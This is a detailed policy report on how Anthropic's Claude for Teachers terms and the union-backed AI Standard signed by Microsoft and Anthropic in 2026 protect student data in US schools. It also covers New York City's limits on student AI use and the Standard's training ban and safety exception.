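Suppose a seventh-grade math teacher at a public school uploads a spreadsheet of her 26 pupils' names and autumn test scores to her individual account and asks Claude to divide the class into three groups. Anthropic's data processing agreement explicitly counts test results as student data. If the school maintains the scores, they are also education records under FERPA.

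The district must therefore authorise the disclosure before she uploads the file. It could do this by approving Claude for Teachers for such records and giving her authority to accept the terms. Her head teacher's permission would be enough only if the district had delegated that decision to schools. Goodstack's approval does not authorise the disclosure, because it only confirms where she works.

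By accepting the terms, the teacher warrants (contractually promises) that she has the authority to designate Anthropic as a school official and every right and permission needed to submit the spreadsheet. She also acknowledges that Anthropic's processing of identifiable student data is under the direct control of the customer, who may be the teacher herself if the account is an individual one.

If nobody authorised her, those promises are false and the school may have disclosed records unlawfully. Anthropic still must not train on the file, sell it or use it for advertising. It can close her account if it believes she has misused the service. Under the terms, the customer is responsible for third parties' claims over uploaded material, with some exceptions.

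She could replace the names with numbers, but if the list stays in alphabetical order, anyone with the class register could put the names back. Shuffling the rows and removing details such as birthdays or disabilities would make this much harder, and Claude could still form the groups from the scores.

In a district account, the district has already accepted the terms and designated Anthropic as a school official. The teacher no longer has to make that legal judgement, but she still has to follow district policy, which might let her share test scores but not disability records. The table compares the two routes using Anthropic's terms and help pages.

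| | Individual account | District account |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the K-12 terms | The teacher | An authorised administrator, once for all staff |
| Who designates Anthropic as a school official | The teacher, if the district has delegated that power | The district |
| How Anthropic checks authority | It relies on the teacher's promise | It requires the administrator's confirmation, proof of their role and control of the district's email domain |
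| Who at the school can read or delete the chat | The teacher | The teacher and, if the district turns on the necessary tool, its account owner |
| Who chooses the outside services | The teacher | The district, with none switched on at first |

### The district offering

Anthropic opened the district version the same day it replaced the examples. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026), it is a free form of the company's Enterprise plan, with the same usage limits as individual teacher accounts. Charges for extra use are off unless an administrator turns them on. This largely answered Phillips's objection that districts would have to pay for control, at least while the offer lasts.

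Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district* describes the procedure. An administrator accepts the terms and sends proof of their position, which Goodstack checks. The administrator then proves control of the district's email domain by adding a code to the domain's DNS records, which a classroom teacher normally cannot do. The district then connects its login system so that staff can sign in to Claude with their usual school accounts. Administrators can assign roles, choose which models and features each teacher may use, write instructions that apply to everyone, and track usage.

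The district can also take over accounts that teachers have already opened with their school addresses. Teachers then have 30 days to move their material into the district's organisation or start afresh. Some material cannot be moved, so Anthropic advises teachers to download their work first. If a teacher does nothing, Anthropic closes the old account and deletes its data under its retention rules. A new organisation starts with 500 places, so any large district would need to request more; New York City, for example, has roughly 81,000 teachers.

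These controls work through the district's email domain. Administrators can stop staff from creating personal Claude accounts with a school address, but a teacher could still open a consumer account with a private one. The K-12 terms would not cover that account, and Anthropic could train on its conversations if the user allowed it. A district would need its own rules, and perhaps network blocks, to keep teachers from using such accounts.

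District control also lets the employer see more of what teachers do. Anthropic tells teachers on its help page that the account's primary owner can use a tool called the Compliance API to read or delete any member's chats, files and projects. A district may need this access to investigate a leaked roster, but it could also use it to read a teacher's unfinished lesson plans or a draft complaint about working conditions.

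## September 2026: Microsoft signs the Standard first

Ten days after Anthropic rewrote its examples for teachers, Microsoft became the first company to sign the Standard. Brad Smith signed electronically for the company on the morning of Labor Day, 7 September 2026. Weingarten signed for the Academy that afternoon, under her title as president of the AFT. The two announced the agreement in New York on 9 September, together with Mulgrew.

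### Drafting and aims

The AFT said the negotiations took months, but its announcement doesn't give their exact length or name a drafter. The talks must have lasted more than three months, since Weingarten said on 27 May that they were under way.

Much of the 31-page document resembles a union's campaign material. The preamble includes the line "Teachers are not beta testers", and "When in doubt, protect the student" appears on every page. Other passages probably came from Microsoft. One paragraph in an addendum describes the company's handling of data in the first person and offers, "We can assist in identifying the relevant services". A note on services that store no prompts uses an OpenAI service as its example, and the list of parties has blank spaces for more companies. The drafters evidently wrote a common form for several companies and put most of Microsoft's details in the addenda.

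Weingarten said the aims were to protect children's data, give schools control over AI in the classroom and inform parents. She insisted on terms that schools could enforce, and called anything less "simply a wish list". Mulgrew stressed that districts would be able to end contracts and seek damages. He said teachers needed to be able to answer a parent with two jobs who sees a teacher using AI and asks what is happening to their child's data.

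Smith talked mainly about trust. Sparks reported that Smith wanted the agreement to "have teeth", including audits, so that people could have confidence in the technology their children use at school. Microsoft's fact sheet describes the commitments as principles the company has "long championed". Microsoft probably also had a commercial motive. Two of the country's largest school districts had just restricted students' use of AI, and a common standard would put similar duties on Microsoft's competitors.

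### The start date

The new terms became available to schools on 1 November, but accounts differed on whether a district had to do anything to get them. In *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*, Gioino (2026) reported that Smith said the protections would take effect that day for every district Microsoft works with, even if the district took no action. In its fact sheet, Microsoft promised only to make the terms available, and said districts "can add them" to new or existing agreements without renegotiating or renewing. K-12 Dive described the arrangement in the same way as the fact sheet.

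The signed text supports the fact sheet, because the principles apply to products that the company provides to a customer "who has opted in". Smith may have meant that Microsoft would follow the principles everywhere as a matter of practice, but a district that wants a contractual right to them still has to add them. Microsoft moved faster than required, as the Standard gave it until 6 December, 90 days after signing, to make the protections available.

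### The ten principles

In brief, the Standard requires the following:

1. **Training:** The company may not train AI models on data from students, educators or schools, with a narrow exception for safety and security.
2. **Data minimisation:** The company may collect only the data it strictly needs to deliver the product.
3. **Ownership:** Schools and students own their data, and the company may not sell it or use it for advertising.
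4. **Human oversight:** AI may not make decisions for educators or students without the possibility of human review.
5. **Accountability:** The company must hold independent certificates, report data breaches within 72 hours and correct violations.
6. **Security:** The company must protect and restrict access to data, and have outsiders test its defences every year.
7. **Families:** The company must explain its products in plain language.
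8. **Equity:** Products must be accessible and work fairly for different groups of students.
9. **Control over changes:** Schools can switch major new features on or off and take their data to another provider.
10. **Long-term responsibility:** The bans on training and on selling data continue after the contract ends.

### What Microsoft obtained

Three provisions make the Standard easier for Microsoft to meet. The AFT's announcement mentions none of them.

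The definition of an educational product matters most. The Standard covers only generative AI services or features "primarily designed and marketed" for students, educators and administrators, who log in under an agreement with the school. It excludes general-purpose products for office work, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing and software development, even when a school licenses them. The Standard therefore applies when a teacher asks a lesson-planning tool built for schools to adapt a worksheet for a named pupil, but probably not when she asks a general office assistant to do the same. In that case, only the law and the district's ordinary contract protect the pupil.

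Many Microsoft products are close to this boundary. Teach, the lesson-planning assistant in the Copilot app, probably qualifies because the definition includes individual features. Copilot Notebooks are harder to classify. Sparks reported that Microsoft promotes them as an AI workspace built around students' own materials, but Copilot itself is a general assistant. The signed copy doesn't list the covered products. An addendum has a space for the name of the product the Academy will use, but it was blank at signing, and the parties had 90 days to fill it in.

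The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic contains the same exclusion, so it is part of the common text rather than a special term for Microsoft. The exclusion is still particularly valuable to Microsoft, which sells schools a suite of office software.

Microsoft also obtained an exemption from Principle 2's list of prohibited practices for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, two tools that help students practise public speaking. The list includes collecting voice prints, tracking a student's gaze, inferring emotions and building long-term profiles. Software that listens to a rehearsal and comments on the delivery could easily come close to some of these. The addendum that grants the exemption describes the tools as processing only the data needed for coaching, during an activity the user has started, without monitoring or profiling students.

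If that description is accurate, the exemption is broader than the two speech tools require. It covers the whole list, including keystroke logging and continuous location tracking, which a speech coach has no obvious reason to use. Microsoft does not need the explicit written approval that a school must give before other products use any of these practices. The other principles, including the ban on training, still apply to the speech tools.

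The third concession concerns certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI systems. Principle 5 requires this certificate or an equivalent, but a company still working towards it may sign if it gives a target date. Microsoft had not completed an independent assessment of its educational products and set a target of 31 December 2027. It could therefore go almost 16 months of the two-year agreement without the only certificate on the list that deals specifically with AI.

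For Microsoft 365, its general office suite, Microsoft did have certificates for information security (ISO 27001) and privacy management (ISO 27701), both valid until 28 July 2027. Its latest SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls over a period, dated from September 2025. A letter extended that assurance through August 2026, so a new report was due soon after Smith signed. ISO 42001, the standard for the missing AI certificate, tests a company's management procedures rather than the answers a chatbot gives to a child, so the lack of a certificate does not mean that the products are unsafe. But the unions presented the Standard as stricter than existing practice, and Microsoft could continue without this certificate for more than a year.

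### Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies

On the day of the announcement, the AFT was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI. "They both have expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement," Weingarten said. She hoped they would sign soon and wanted the text to become an industry standard. She also said the union would keep pressing for state and federal laws.

Anthropic responded warmly but did not commit to signing. "We applaud all efforts to drive responsible AI use in education," it said, adding that it had been working with the AFT on "a gold standard for safety and privacy". OpenAI had not replied to Gioino's requests for comment when her article appeared, so the only account of its position came from Weingarten.

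The AFT (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had signed, two months after Microsoft. As of early December 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to be the only signatories. Neither OpenAI nor Google has announced an agreement to the Standard.

### New York City's limits on student use

On 2 September, a week before Microsoft's announcement, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a moratorium for the 2026–27 school year on generative AI that students use themselves. It applies from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it affects nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of enrolment.

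High schools are outside the moratorium but have strict limits of their own. Samuels, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, sets out the rules by grade:

| Grades | Generative AI used by students | Individual screen use in class |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | Not allowed | None |
| 3 to 5 | Not allowed | No more than 30 minutes a day recommended |
| 6 to 8 | Not allowed | No more than 45 minutes a day recommended |
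| 9 to 12 | Only in approved pilots and career programmes, with a teacher supervising | No daily limit set |

In every grade, students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need, and AI companions are forbidden. All high school students must take two 45-minute lessons about AI.

The high school pilots use five products, including Quill for reading and writing and Edia for mathematics. The pilots are limited to 50,000 students, roughly one in six of the city's high schoolers, and to five classes per school. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mamdani stressed that none of the products is a chatbot and that the city was not bringing ChatGPT or Claude into its curricula. The city also said it would switch off the AI in more than 38 programs that schools had been allowed to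 use. Schools must stop using any program whose AI cannot be turned off.

News reports described these rules differently. Gioino called them a moratorium on AI in public schools, which is too broad because it leaves out the high schools' exceptions and teachers' own use. Sparks wrote of a ban in elementary, middle and "most high schools". That may prove close to the practical effect, but the policy lets any high school apply for a pilot rather than dividing high schools into permitted and banned ones.

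Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work if the city has approved the tool for privacy and security. They may not use it to grade, monitor behaviour or decide a student's placement or promotion. Schools and staff may not accept gifts from vendors, including free software that would normally cost money. That rule could affect Claude for Teachers, which is a free version of a paid service.

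The AFT said New York had adopted its framework. The city's rules resemble Weingarten's May programme, but they go further for middle schools, where she had asked for supervision rather than a ban. The mayor's announcement does not mention the AFT, and Samuels attributes the policy partly to a public consultation in the spring. Los Angeles announced its own moratorium on student-facing AI in the same week, and Weingarten supported both policies.

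### Why the UFT supported both

The UFT could support both a moratorium and a contract with an AI company because the moratorium keeps younger pupils from using AI but does not stop their teachers from pasting pupils' work into a lesson-planning tool. The Standard is meant to protect that data.

Mulgrew said the union did not consider AI appropriate from kindergarten through eighth grade "at this point in time". He wanted teachers already trained in AI to examine the products and decide what suited each grade before the city thought about lifting the moratorium. The Standard could help with that review, since it requires companies to publish their products' known limitations. Weingarten supported the moratorium because of cognitive offloading, the concern she had raised in May, which a privacy contract does not address.

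In its statement on the city's policy, the UFT said the ban on individual screen use through second grade "makes sense", but that the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered" and lacked details.

Some children's advocates thought the Microsoft deal could weaken the case for keeping AI out of classrooms. In April, more than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called for a moratorium on AI in schools. Josh Golin, who directs the advocacy group Fairplay, praised the unions for stepping in where legislators had not. But he said in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* that the agreement "elides the most important question of all", whether students should use AI products in school. He wanted a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. In its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Fairplay said it hoped the deal would not "fool schools" into thinking such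 products are safe and effective for children.

Golin was right about the text. The AFT's May programme called for keeping student-facing AI out of elementary schools, but the Standard doesn't require this. It requires companies to let schools set limits by grade and age, and leaves each district to decide whether to set them. New York used its own authority to keep AI away from second-graders. A district without a similar policy could adopt the Standard in full and still give second-graders an AI tutor.

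## October and November 2026: Anthropic signs

On 10 November 2026 the AFT and the UFT announced that Anthropic had signed the Standard, two months after Microsoft. The agreement covers Claude for Teachers in accounts that school districts manage. It does not cover ordinary Claude accounts, and its wording is unclear about whether it covers accounts teachers open for themselves.

### The date of signing

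The file name of the signed copy suggests a date of 22 October, but Modan reported that the agreement took effect on 10 November. The two dates are hard to reconcile because the principles are "effective from the date signed" under the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic.

The parties probably signed before the announcement. The AFT created the web page for its press release on the afternoon of 9 November, and K-12 Dive published Modan's article at 5 a.m. the next day, so the deal must have been ready by then. NJTODAY.NEWS, relying on the union's release, reported that Anthropic had already committed to the principles and that the announcement formally put them into effect. Most likely, the parties signed in October and chose 10 November as the public starting date. The October date is uncertain because a date in a file name may only show when someone saved the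 document.

Anthropic has 90 days to make the Standard's protections available to schools that ask for them, and the agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it in writing. If the parties signed on 22 October, the 90 days end on 20 January 2027 and the agreement expires in October 2028. If the periods run from 10 November, the 90 days end on 8 February 2027 and the agreement expires in November 2028.

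### The Academy as the contracting party

The unions presented the agreement as their own, but the contract is between Anthropic and the Academy. The Academy may be a customer that uses AI products to train teachers, and it administers a standard that any American school district can ask to include in its own contract. A company that fails to meet the requirements may not serve the Academy or claim to meet the Standard.

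The AFT has a stronger position in the contract than the UFT, at least in the version Microsoft signed. Weingarten signed that version for the Academy as president of the AFT, and the AFT itself can remove a company from the Standard after an unresolved breach and ask a court for an urgent order. Mulgrew's union, the UFT, helped found the Academy but has no signature line and no such rights, so it could not take a company to court on its own under those terms.

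The National Academy for AI Instruction, which is supposed to hold Anthropic to its promises, also lists the company as a partner on its *Partnerships* page. This is awkward, although Anthropic has less financial influence than the other companies, and the Academy could lose its small contribution without much harm to the budget.

### What the unions and Anthropic announced

The unions' announcement reduced the ten principles to three commitments, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026):

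- **Data:** Anthropic may use student data only for authorised educational purposes. It may never sell the data or use them for targeted advertising. Schools control how long the company keeps the data and when it deletes them.
- **Human responsibility:** AI products must have safeguards designed for schools. Educators remain responsible for teaching and for other decisions with serious consequences for students.
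- **Transparency:** Anthropic must tell schools, educators and families in plain language how its products work, what data they collect, where they fall short and which safeguards apply.

Anthropic's data processing agreement already prohibited selling student data or using it for targeted advertising. The company's K-12 terms also make the customer responsible for deciding whether Claude's answers are suitable and when a person should review them. The statement that educators "remain responsible" therefore confirms schools' existing duty as much as it protects teachers' authority. The transparency commitment adds more, particularly for families, who are not parties to the K-12 terms.

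This summary leaves out the ban on AI training, which is the first of the ten principles. Anthropic had promised in July not to train on teachers' conversations, so the unions may have thought the ban was no longer news.

Weingarten said that guardrails on AI mattered as much as the training the union gives teachers. She wanted lawmakers to write the Standard into law, and pointed out that the parties had reached the agreement "in the almost total absence of federal and state AI regulation", which was more careful than the AFT's claim in September that schools lacked any meaningful rules. Her description of the contract as the way to build a world where technology "can never replace human judgment, relationships or responsibility" was less careful, because the agreement regulates what an AI company does with its educational products. A district could comply with it and still cut teaching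 posts because it expects AI to save work.

Mulgrew said that teachers' unions were trying to hold AI companies accountable because the federal government had not stepped in. He was heartened that Anthropic valued student privacy.

Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said the company must protect and enhance the work of teachers. "That is only possible if teachers, students and school systems trust us," she said. She promised that Anthropic would honour the agreements and build on them in its education work worldwide. The agreement defines a school customer as an educational body in the United States, so her promise about work in other countries is a statement of intent.

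The AFT also said the agreement made its standards enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools". NJTODAY.NEWS's two articles give no exact number and name no districts. The figure presumably covers schools in districts that use Claude for Teachers. The AFT says the terms apply automatically in those districts, although the contract provides for districts to request them.

### The Anthropic and Microsoft copies compared

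Both copies carry the label "Version 1.0" and the date September 2026. From the preamble to the opening of Principle 1, the wording is the same except for trifles such as "subprocessors" in one copy and "sub processors" in the other. The matching text includes:

- all 13 definitions, among them those of student data, training and educational products;
- the rule that a company must follow all ten principles for every educational product it supplies to a customer that has opted in;
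- the two-year term, and the Academy's right to end a company's participation after a serious breach that the company fails to correct;
- the rule that the Standard cannot weaken any protection the law already gives;
- the basic ban on training, which extends to de-identified data.

These clauses matter because a company could have weakened the whole agreement by narrowing a definition. Anthropic obtained no such change. It accepted the same broad definition of student data as Microsoft and benefits from the same exclusion of general-purpose products.

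Anthropic's copy has 29 pages and Microsoft's has 31. Microsoft's agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction has enough company-specific material to explain the difference. It includes about a page on how Microsoft handles data, long notes on its certificates, an exemption for two speech-coaching tools, and spaces for seven more companies to join. The shorter length of Anthropic's copy is therefore poor evidence that it negotiated away any of the principles.

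Anthropic signed a separate copy instead of using one of the signature spaces in Microsoft's. The general terms in Microsoft's copy require all parties to sign any amendment. With separate contracts, the Academy can revise its terms with one company without the other's consent, which makes it easier to correct mistakes or add rules for a new product. But the two companies' terms could also diverge while both continue to advertise the same Standard.

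A company's special arrangements go in Addendum C, where Microsoft recorded its exemption and its lack of an AI management certificate. The news accounts of Anthropic's signing mention no exemption, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because the AFT's September announcement did not mention Microsoft's either. Anthropic probably had less need for one, since students are not allowed to use Claude for Teachers and the company collects no data directly from them under its school contract.

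The contract also includes a checklist of certificates and other assurances, which in Microsoft's copy covers information security, privacy management, AI management, accessibility, and compliance with FERPA and COPPA. Anthropic's K-12 documents address some of these points. Outside auditors examine the company every year, and customers can request reports such as SOC 2. Anthropic publishes an accessibility report and aims to meet level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2, a widely used technical standard. It also agrees to act as a school official under FERPA. But the audit clause names only SOC 2, as an example, and refers customers to a company website for current certificates, so it does not establish whether Anthropic met all the certification requirements when it signed.

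### Which accounts and tools are covered

A fourth-grade teacher might ask Claude to simplify a reading passage for a named pupil with dyslexia. The Standard protects her prompt only if the product is designed and marketed mainly for education, she logs in under an agreement between Anthropic and an American educational body, and that body has opted in to the principles.

| Account or tool | Educational product? | Agreement with the school? | Covered? |
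|---|---|---|---|
| District's Claude for Teachers account | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the district has the terms |
| Teacher's individual Claude for Teachers account | Yes | Depends on the teacher's authority and the district's contracts | Unclear |
| Teacher's ordinary Claude account | No | No | No |
| Outside tool connected to Claude | Not Anthropic's product | Only if the school has one with the tool's maker | Probably not for data the tool receives |

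#### District accounts

The district account is the simplest case, but it contains two general-purpose tools, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The Standard excludes general-purpose products, including those for software development and "workplace-assistance".

The agreement is better read as covering both tools when a teacher uses them through Claude for Teachers, because Anthropic sells the package to schools as a single product and advertises these tools for tasks such as reviewing exit tickets. A company could argue the opposite, because the definition refers to "services or features". That wording might allow it to assess each tool separately, and neither was made mainly for schools. The Academy and Anthropic could settle the question by listing the covered products. They have good reason to do so, because Cowork is the tool most likely to receive a whole class's records at once.

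The Standard would probably not apply to a district that buys Claude on a general business plan, even if teachers used the account only for lesson planning. The district has an agreement with Anthropic, but the product is not mainly educational.

#### Individual teachers' accounts

A teacher with an individual Claude for Teachers account uses the same educational product, but she is not an "educational entity". According to Anthropic's help page, she accepts the K-12 terms herself. The school may count as the customer if she has authority to sign for it, which few teachers do.

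The Standard might also cover her account through her school's contract. Under the K-12 terms, if her school has a separate written agreement with Anthropic, that agreement governs the company's relationship with her. A district that has added the Standard to its contract could therefore argue that the Standard protects teachers who signed up on their own. If the district has no contract, this argument fails, and the teacher still has the K-12 terms, including their ban on training, but probably not the Standard's additional rights.

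The AFT's announcement does not remove the doubt, because it refers to Anthropic's existing agreements with school districts. Anthropic could remove the doubt by promising to apply the principles to every verified teacher account. That promise would be valuable because the company offered individual accounts for more than six weeks before it opened the district version.

#### Ordinary Claude accounts

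If the same teacher pastes the passage into her personal Claude account, the Standard does not apply, because the product is for general use and the school is not a party to the contract. Anthropic's consumer terms apply instead, and they permit training if she has allowed it. The pupil's information is just as sensitive, and the teacher may notice little difference on the screen.

#### Outside tools

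The teacher might also connect Claude to Diffit, another company's service for adapting teaching materials, and ask Claude to use it for the passage. One copy of the pupil's information could then be in the teacher's Claude conversation, with whatever protection her account provides, and another could be with Diffit, subject to Diffit's terms and any contract it has with the school.

Anthropic's K-12 terms disclaim responsibility for such tools. The Microsoft copy of the Standard has a similar but narrower exclusion. Its ban on training by a company's partners does not cover AI models that users add themselves. The Standard also binds a company's contractors and subprocessors, the outside firms that process data on its behalf. Anthropic's data processing agreement defines a subprocessor as a firm that Anthropic engages. Here the teacher or district chooses the tool, which weakens any objection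 from a school that the Standard binds the tool's maker as a subprocessor.

Learning Commons is a harder case because its database comes with Claude for Teachers. The privacy risk is lower, though, because Claude can look up a state's fourth-grade reading standards without sending a pupil's name.

The Standard probably does not cover the reverse arrangement either, in which a school buys another company's classroom tool that runs on Claude. The school's contract is then with the tool's maker. Anthropic's signature does not bind that company, which would have to sign the Standard itself.

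### Free access until July 2028

On 13 November, three days after the announcement, Anthropic updated its launch post for Claude for Teachers to note that it had extended the free programme through 30 July 2028.

The extension appears to be Anthropic's own decision, not a term of the agreement. Anthropic's note does not mention the unions or the Standard, and the same post still describes the AFT's standards as ones "they're developing". The Microsoft copy of the Standard contains no promise of free access to an AI product. In July, Drew Bent of Anthropic had already told Education Week (2026) that he hoped to keep the product free beyond the first year. Competition may have influenced the timing, since Anthropic's new end date is a month later than OpenAI's for ChatGPT for Teachers.

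Under the original offer, teachers who registered by 30 June 2027 received one free year. The extension is therefore worth most to those who joined early:

| Date of registration | Original end of free access | Added by the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2026, launch day | 14 July 2027 | 1 year and 16 days |
| 10 November 2026, day of the announcement | 10 November 2027 | Almost 9 months |
| 30 June 2027, last day of the original offer | 30 June 2028 | 30 days |

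The earliest users gain a second full school year. Teachers who register after June 2027 may gain more, because they would have received nothing under the original offer and the revised post no longer gives a registration deadline.

The benefit to districts is less certain. In August, Anthropic promised a free year to districts that signed up by 30 June 2027, but the November note mentions only the "free Claude for Teachers program". If the extension includes districts, one that joined on 28 August 2026 gains about 11 months. Districts should get the end date in writing before they plan around the product.

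The free period will end about three months before the agreement's two-year term ends. A district that wants to keep using Claude will therefore have to consider its price at the start of a school year, and then find out within weeks whether Anthropic and the Academy have renewed the Standard.

### Reaction to the signing

Anthropic's signing attracted little independent analysis. NJTODAY.NEWS published articles on 11 and 12 November. Both were based on information from the AFT, and neither quoted anyone outside the unions and the company. In Taiwan, *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準* (何, 2026) relayed a report from the trade publication Campus Security Today. The Taiwanese article stated as fact that the terms apply automatically, a claim NJTODAY.NEWS had attributed to the AFT.

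Education Week was more cautious, writing in its summary of *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) that the company "will allow districts more contract protections". This is closer to the contract, which leaves districts to ask for the terms. The headline could still mislead a teacher with an individual or ordinary account into thinking that the agreement protects her too.

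Josh Golin of Fairplay objected in September that the Microsoft deal avoided the question of whether students should use AI at all. That objection applies less to the Anthropic agreement, which covers a product that students are not allowed to use. Joe Phillips, who blocked Claude for Teachers in his district, had complained that AI companies recruit teachers one by one. His complaint still applies, because it is least clear that the Standard protects the accounts he objected to.

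## What the agreement says about student data and model training

Principles 1, 2, 3 and 10 of the Standard govern what data Anthropic may collect from a school that has adopted it, how long the company may keep the data and whether it may train on them. They ban more kinds of training than Anthropic's school contract does, but they allow some training for safety purposes and give the company longer to delete data than it normally takes.

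The copy of the agreement that the National Academy for AI Instruction signed with Microsoft is the best guide to everything after the opening of the training ban, though Anthropic's wording could differ in places.

### Which data the Standard protects

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic defines Student Data as any information "directly related to an identifiable student". Examples include names, grades, prompts, device identifiers, location, sound recordings and metadata. Anyone unsure whether something is Student Data must treat it as Student Data.

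Covered Data is a wider category that also includes anything that belongs to or comes from educators, administrators and the school when they use an educational product, even if it doesn't identify anyone. Most of the bans apply to Covered Data, so they protect a teacher's lesson plan as well as a pupil's test score. They also protect a pupil's essay that the teacher pastes in after removing the pupil's name.

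Covered Data does not include telemetry, which is technical and operational data about how the product runs, de-identified so that nobody can reasonably link it to a student or educator.

| Information | Student Data? | Covered Data? | Telemetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt stating that a named fourth-grader reads at second-grade level | Yes | Yes | No |
| A teacher's lesson plan that mentions no pupil | No | Yes | No |
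| A pupil's essay without the name | Only if the text still identifies the pupil | Yes | No, because an essay is not technical data |
| A log of one teacher's clicks with her user ID | Probably not | Yes | No, because it identifies her |
| The number of worksheets that all teachers made in a week | No | No | Yes |

Training means any use of data to develop or alter an AI model's weights, parameters or "behaviors". The word "behaviors" extends the definition beyond adjusting weights, because engineers can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. Doing so after studying teachers' chats would apparently count as training. Taken literally, the definition would even cover a memory file, which changes how the model answers one user. But the Standard permits memory files under separate rules, so the definition can't be meant to include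 them.

### The ban on training

Principle 1 forbids Anthropic to use Covered Data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". Benchmarking means measuring a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks, which a company can do without changing the model. Anthropic therefore could not use a collection of 500 essays that teachers had shown Claude to check whether its next model gives better comments.

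The ban covers text, audio, images, video, biometric data, metadata and logs of how people use the product. It also covers data the company has de-identified, combined or transformed. Federal guidance on FERPA lets a company use metadata without identifiers for its own purposes unless its agreement with the school forbids it, as the Standard does.

The Standard also bars synthetic data, meaning artificial material that imitates real examples, if the company used any Covered Data as source material. Without this rule, a company could ask a model to paraphrase each pupil's essay and then train on the paraphrases. These might not share a sentence with the original, but they could keep the pupil's story and characteristic mistakes. Anthropic may still ask Claude to invent an essay by a fictional twelve-year-old. A reader might be unable to tell the paraphrased essays from the invented ones, so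 compliance depends on the company's records of how it made them.

In the copy signed with Microsoft, the ban on training also applies to Covered Data that the company collected before signing, but it does not have to withdraw or retrain models already trained on that data. This probably changes little for Claude for Teachers, because Anthropic promised at launch never to train on conversations in that product. It also does not help a teacher who pasted essays into an ordinary Claude account and allowed training, because that account is not an educational product.

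The ban also continues indefinitely after the contract ends. If Anthropic still had a teacher's 2026 chat in 2036, the company could not train on it, even if Anthropic and the Academy had never renewed their two-year agreement. The same ban applies to Anthropic's subsidiaries, subprocessors and partners.

Principle 1 applies regardless of a customer's consent. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which are part of its school contract, describe a Development Partner Program that lets customers allow the company to train on their data. It is unclear whether Claude for Teachers offers this option. Even if it does, Anthropic could not use it to train on the data of a district that has adopted the Standard.

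Anthropic's K-12 terms allow the company to use customers' feedback about the service. But if a teacher clicks the thumbs-down button, any part of the conversation sent to the company with her feedback is still Covered Data under the Standard, so the training ban applies to it.

### The safety exception

Principle 1 makes one exception, for safety and security. Suppose a teacher asks Claude to comment on an essay in which a pupil has written that nobody would notice if he were gone, and a classifier flags the text as a possible sign of self-harm. The company may process the essay for this purpose only if it meets all the conditions in the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft:

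- The processing must be reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or remedy harm to users or threats to the product's security. The examples include self-harm, child sexual abuse material, grooming, bullying, violence and unauthorised access.
- The company may use the data only for that safety purpose. It may not use them to profile or advertise to anyone, or to develop unrelated products.
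- It may process only the minimum amount of data reasonably necessary.
- It may keep the data only as long as the safety purpose or the law requires, and must then delete or de-identify them.
- It must keep records of what it processed, why, for how long and with what safeguards, and make them available for audit.
- It may not use the data to improve a general-purpose or generative model, except to the limited extent that it is testing or improving a specific safety classifier, safeguard or function.

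The company must prove that it has met these conditions, and anyone applying the exception must interpret it narrowly.

The first condition is an awkward fit for a teacher-only product because it refers to harm to "users", and the pupil who wrote the essay does not use Claude for Teachers. The examples of grooming and bullying suggest that the condition is meant to protect children whether or not they have accounts.

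The last condition lets the company train the classifier on an essay that a reviewer has judged to be a false alarm, which changes the classifier's weights. Allowing this makes sense because a classifier trained on little school writing may flag every essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, and each false alarm can bring a conversation to a human reviewer. The privacy risk is also lower than with a chatbot, because a classifier returns a score and cannot reproduce a pupil's essay for a stranger.

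The words "safeguard" and "functionality" are more troublesome because the exception lets a company build safety functions into a broader model. For example, Anthropic might want to use real conversations to teach Claude itself to respond more carefully when a teacher describes a child's disclosure of abuse. That would improve a safeguard, but it would also train a generative model on some of the most sensitive text in the system.

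The rule of narrow interpretation weighs against allowing this. So does the requirement that the company confirm each year, if the Academy asks, that no improvement derived from Covered Data has passed from its safety systems into another model. But the company could argue that a safeguard inside Claude never passed into another model. The Academy could rule out that argument by limiting the permission to classifiers separate from Claude.

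The exception also sets no maximum storage period. Anthropic may generally hold flagged text for two years, which seems hard to justify for an essay that a reviewer has cleared within a day. When the safety purpose ends, the company may de-identify the text instead of deleting it, but an account of self-harm or abuse can reveal its author even without a name. Although the training ban still applies to the de-identified copy, deletion would protect the pupil better.

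Another of Anthropic's clauses may conflict with the rule on minimum data. The company can designate AI models as "Covered Models", a term unrelated to Covered Data, and then keep and review everything that customers send to them, even if it has promised to store nothing. Anthropic's reason is that it needs to detect attacks spread over many requests. This reason is weaker for a service restricted to verified teachers, though someone could steal a teacher's account.

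The conflict matters mainly to a district that wants prompts deleted at the end of each session. The Standard lets districts choose that setting but allows longer storage for safety. It also recommends that a district's contract specify which document prevails in a conflict, and a district with this concern has good reason to include that term.

The Standard is looser on classifiers than Anthropic's existing K-12 terms, under which the company "may not train models on Customer Content", with no exception for safety. A classifier is a model, so that ban appears to cover it. The Standard cannot reduce any stronger protection in a district's contract, so a district that adds it to the K-12 terms should still be covered by the stricter rule.

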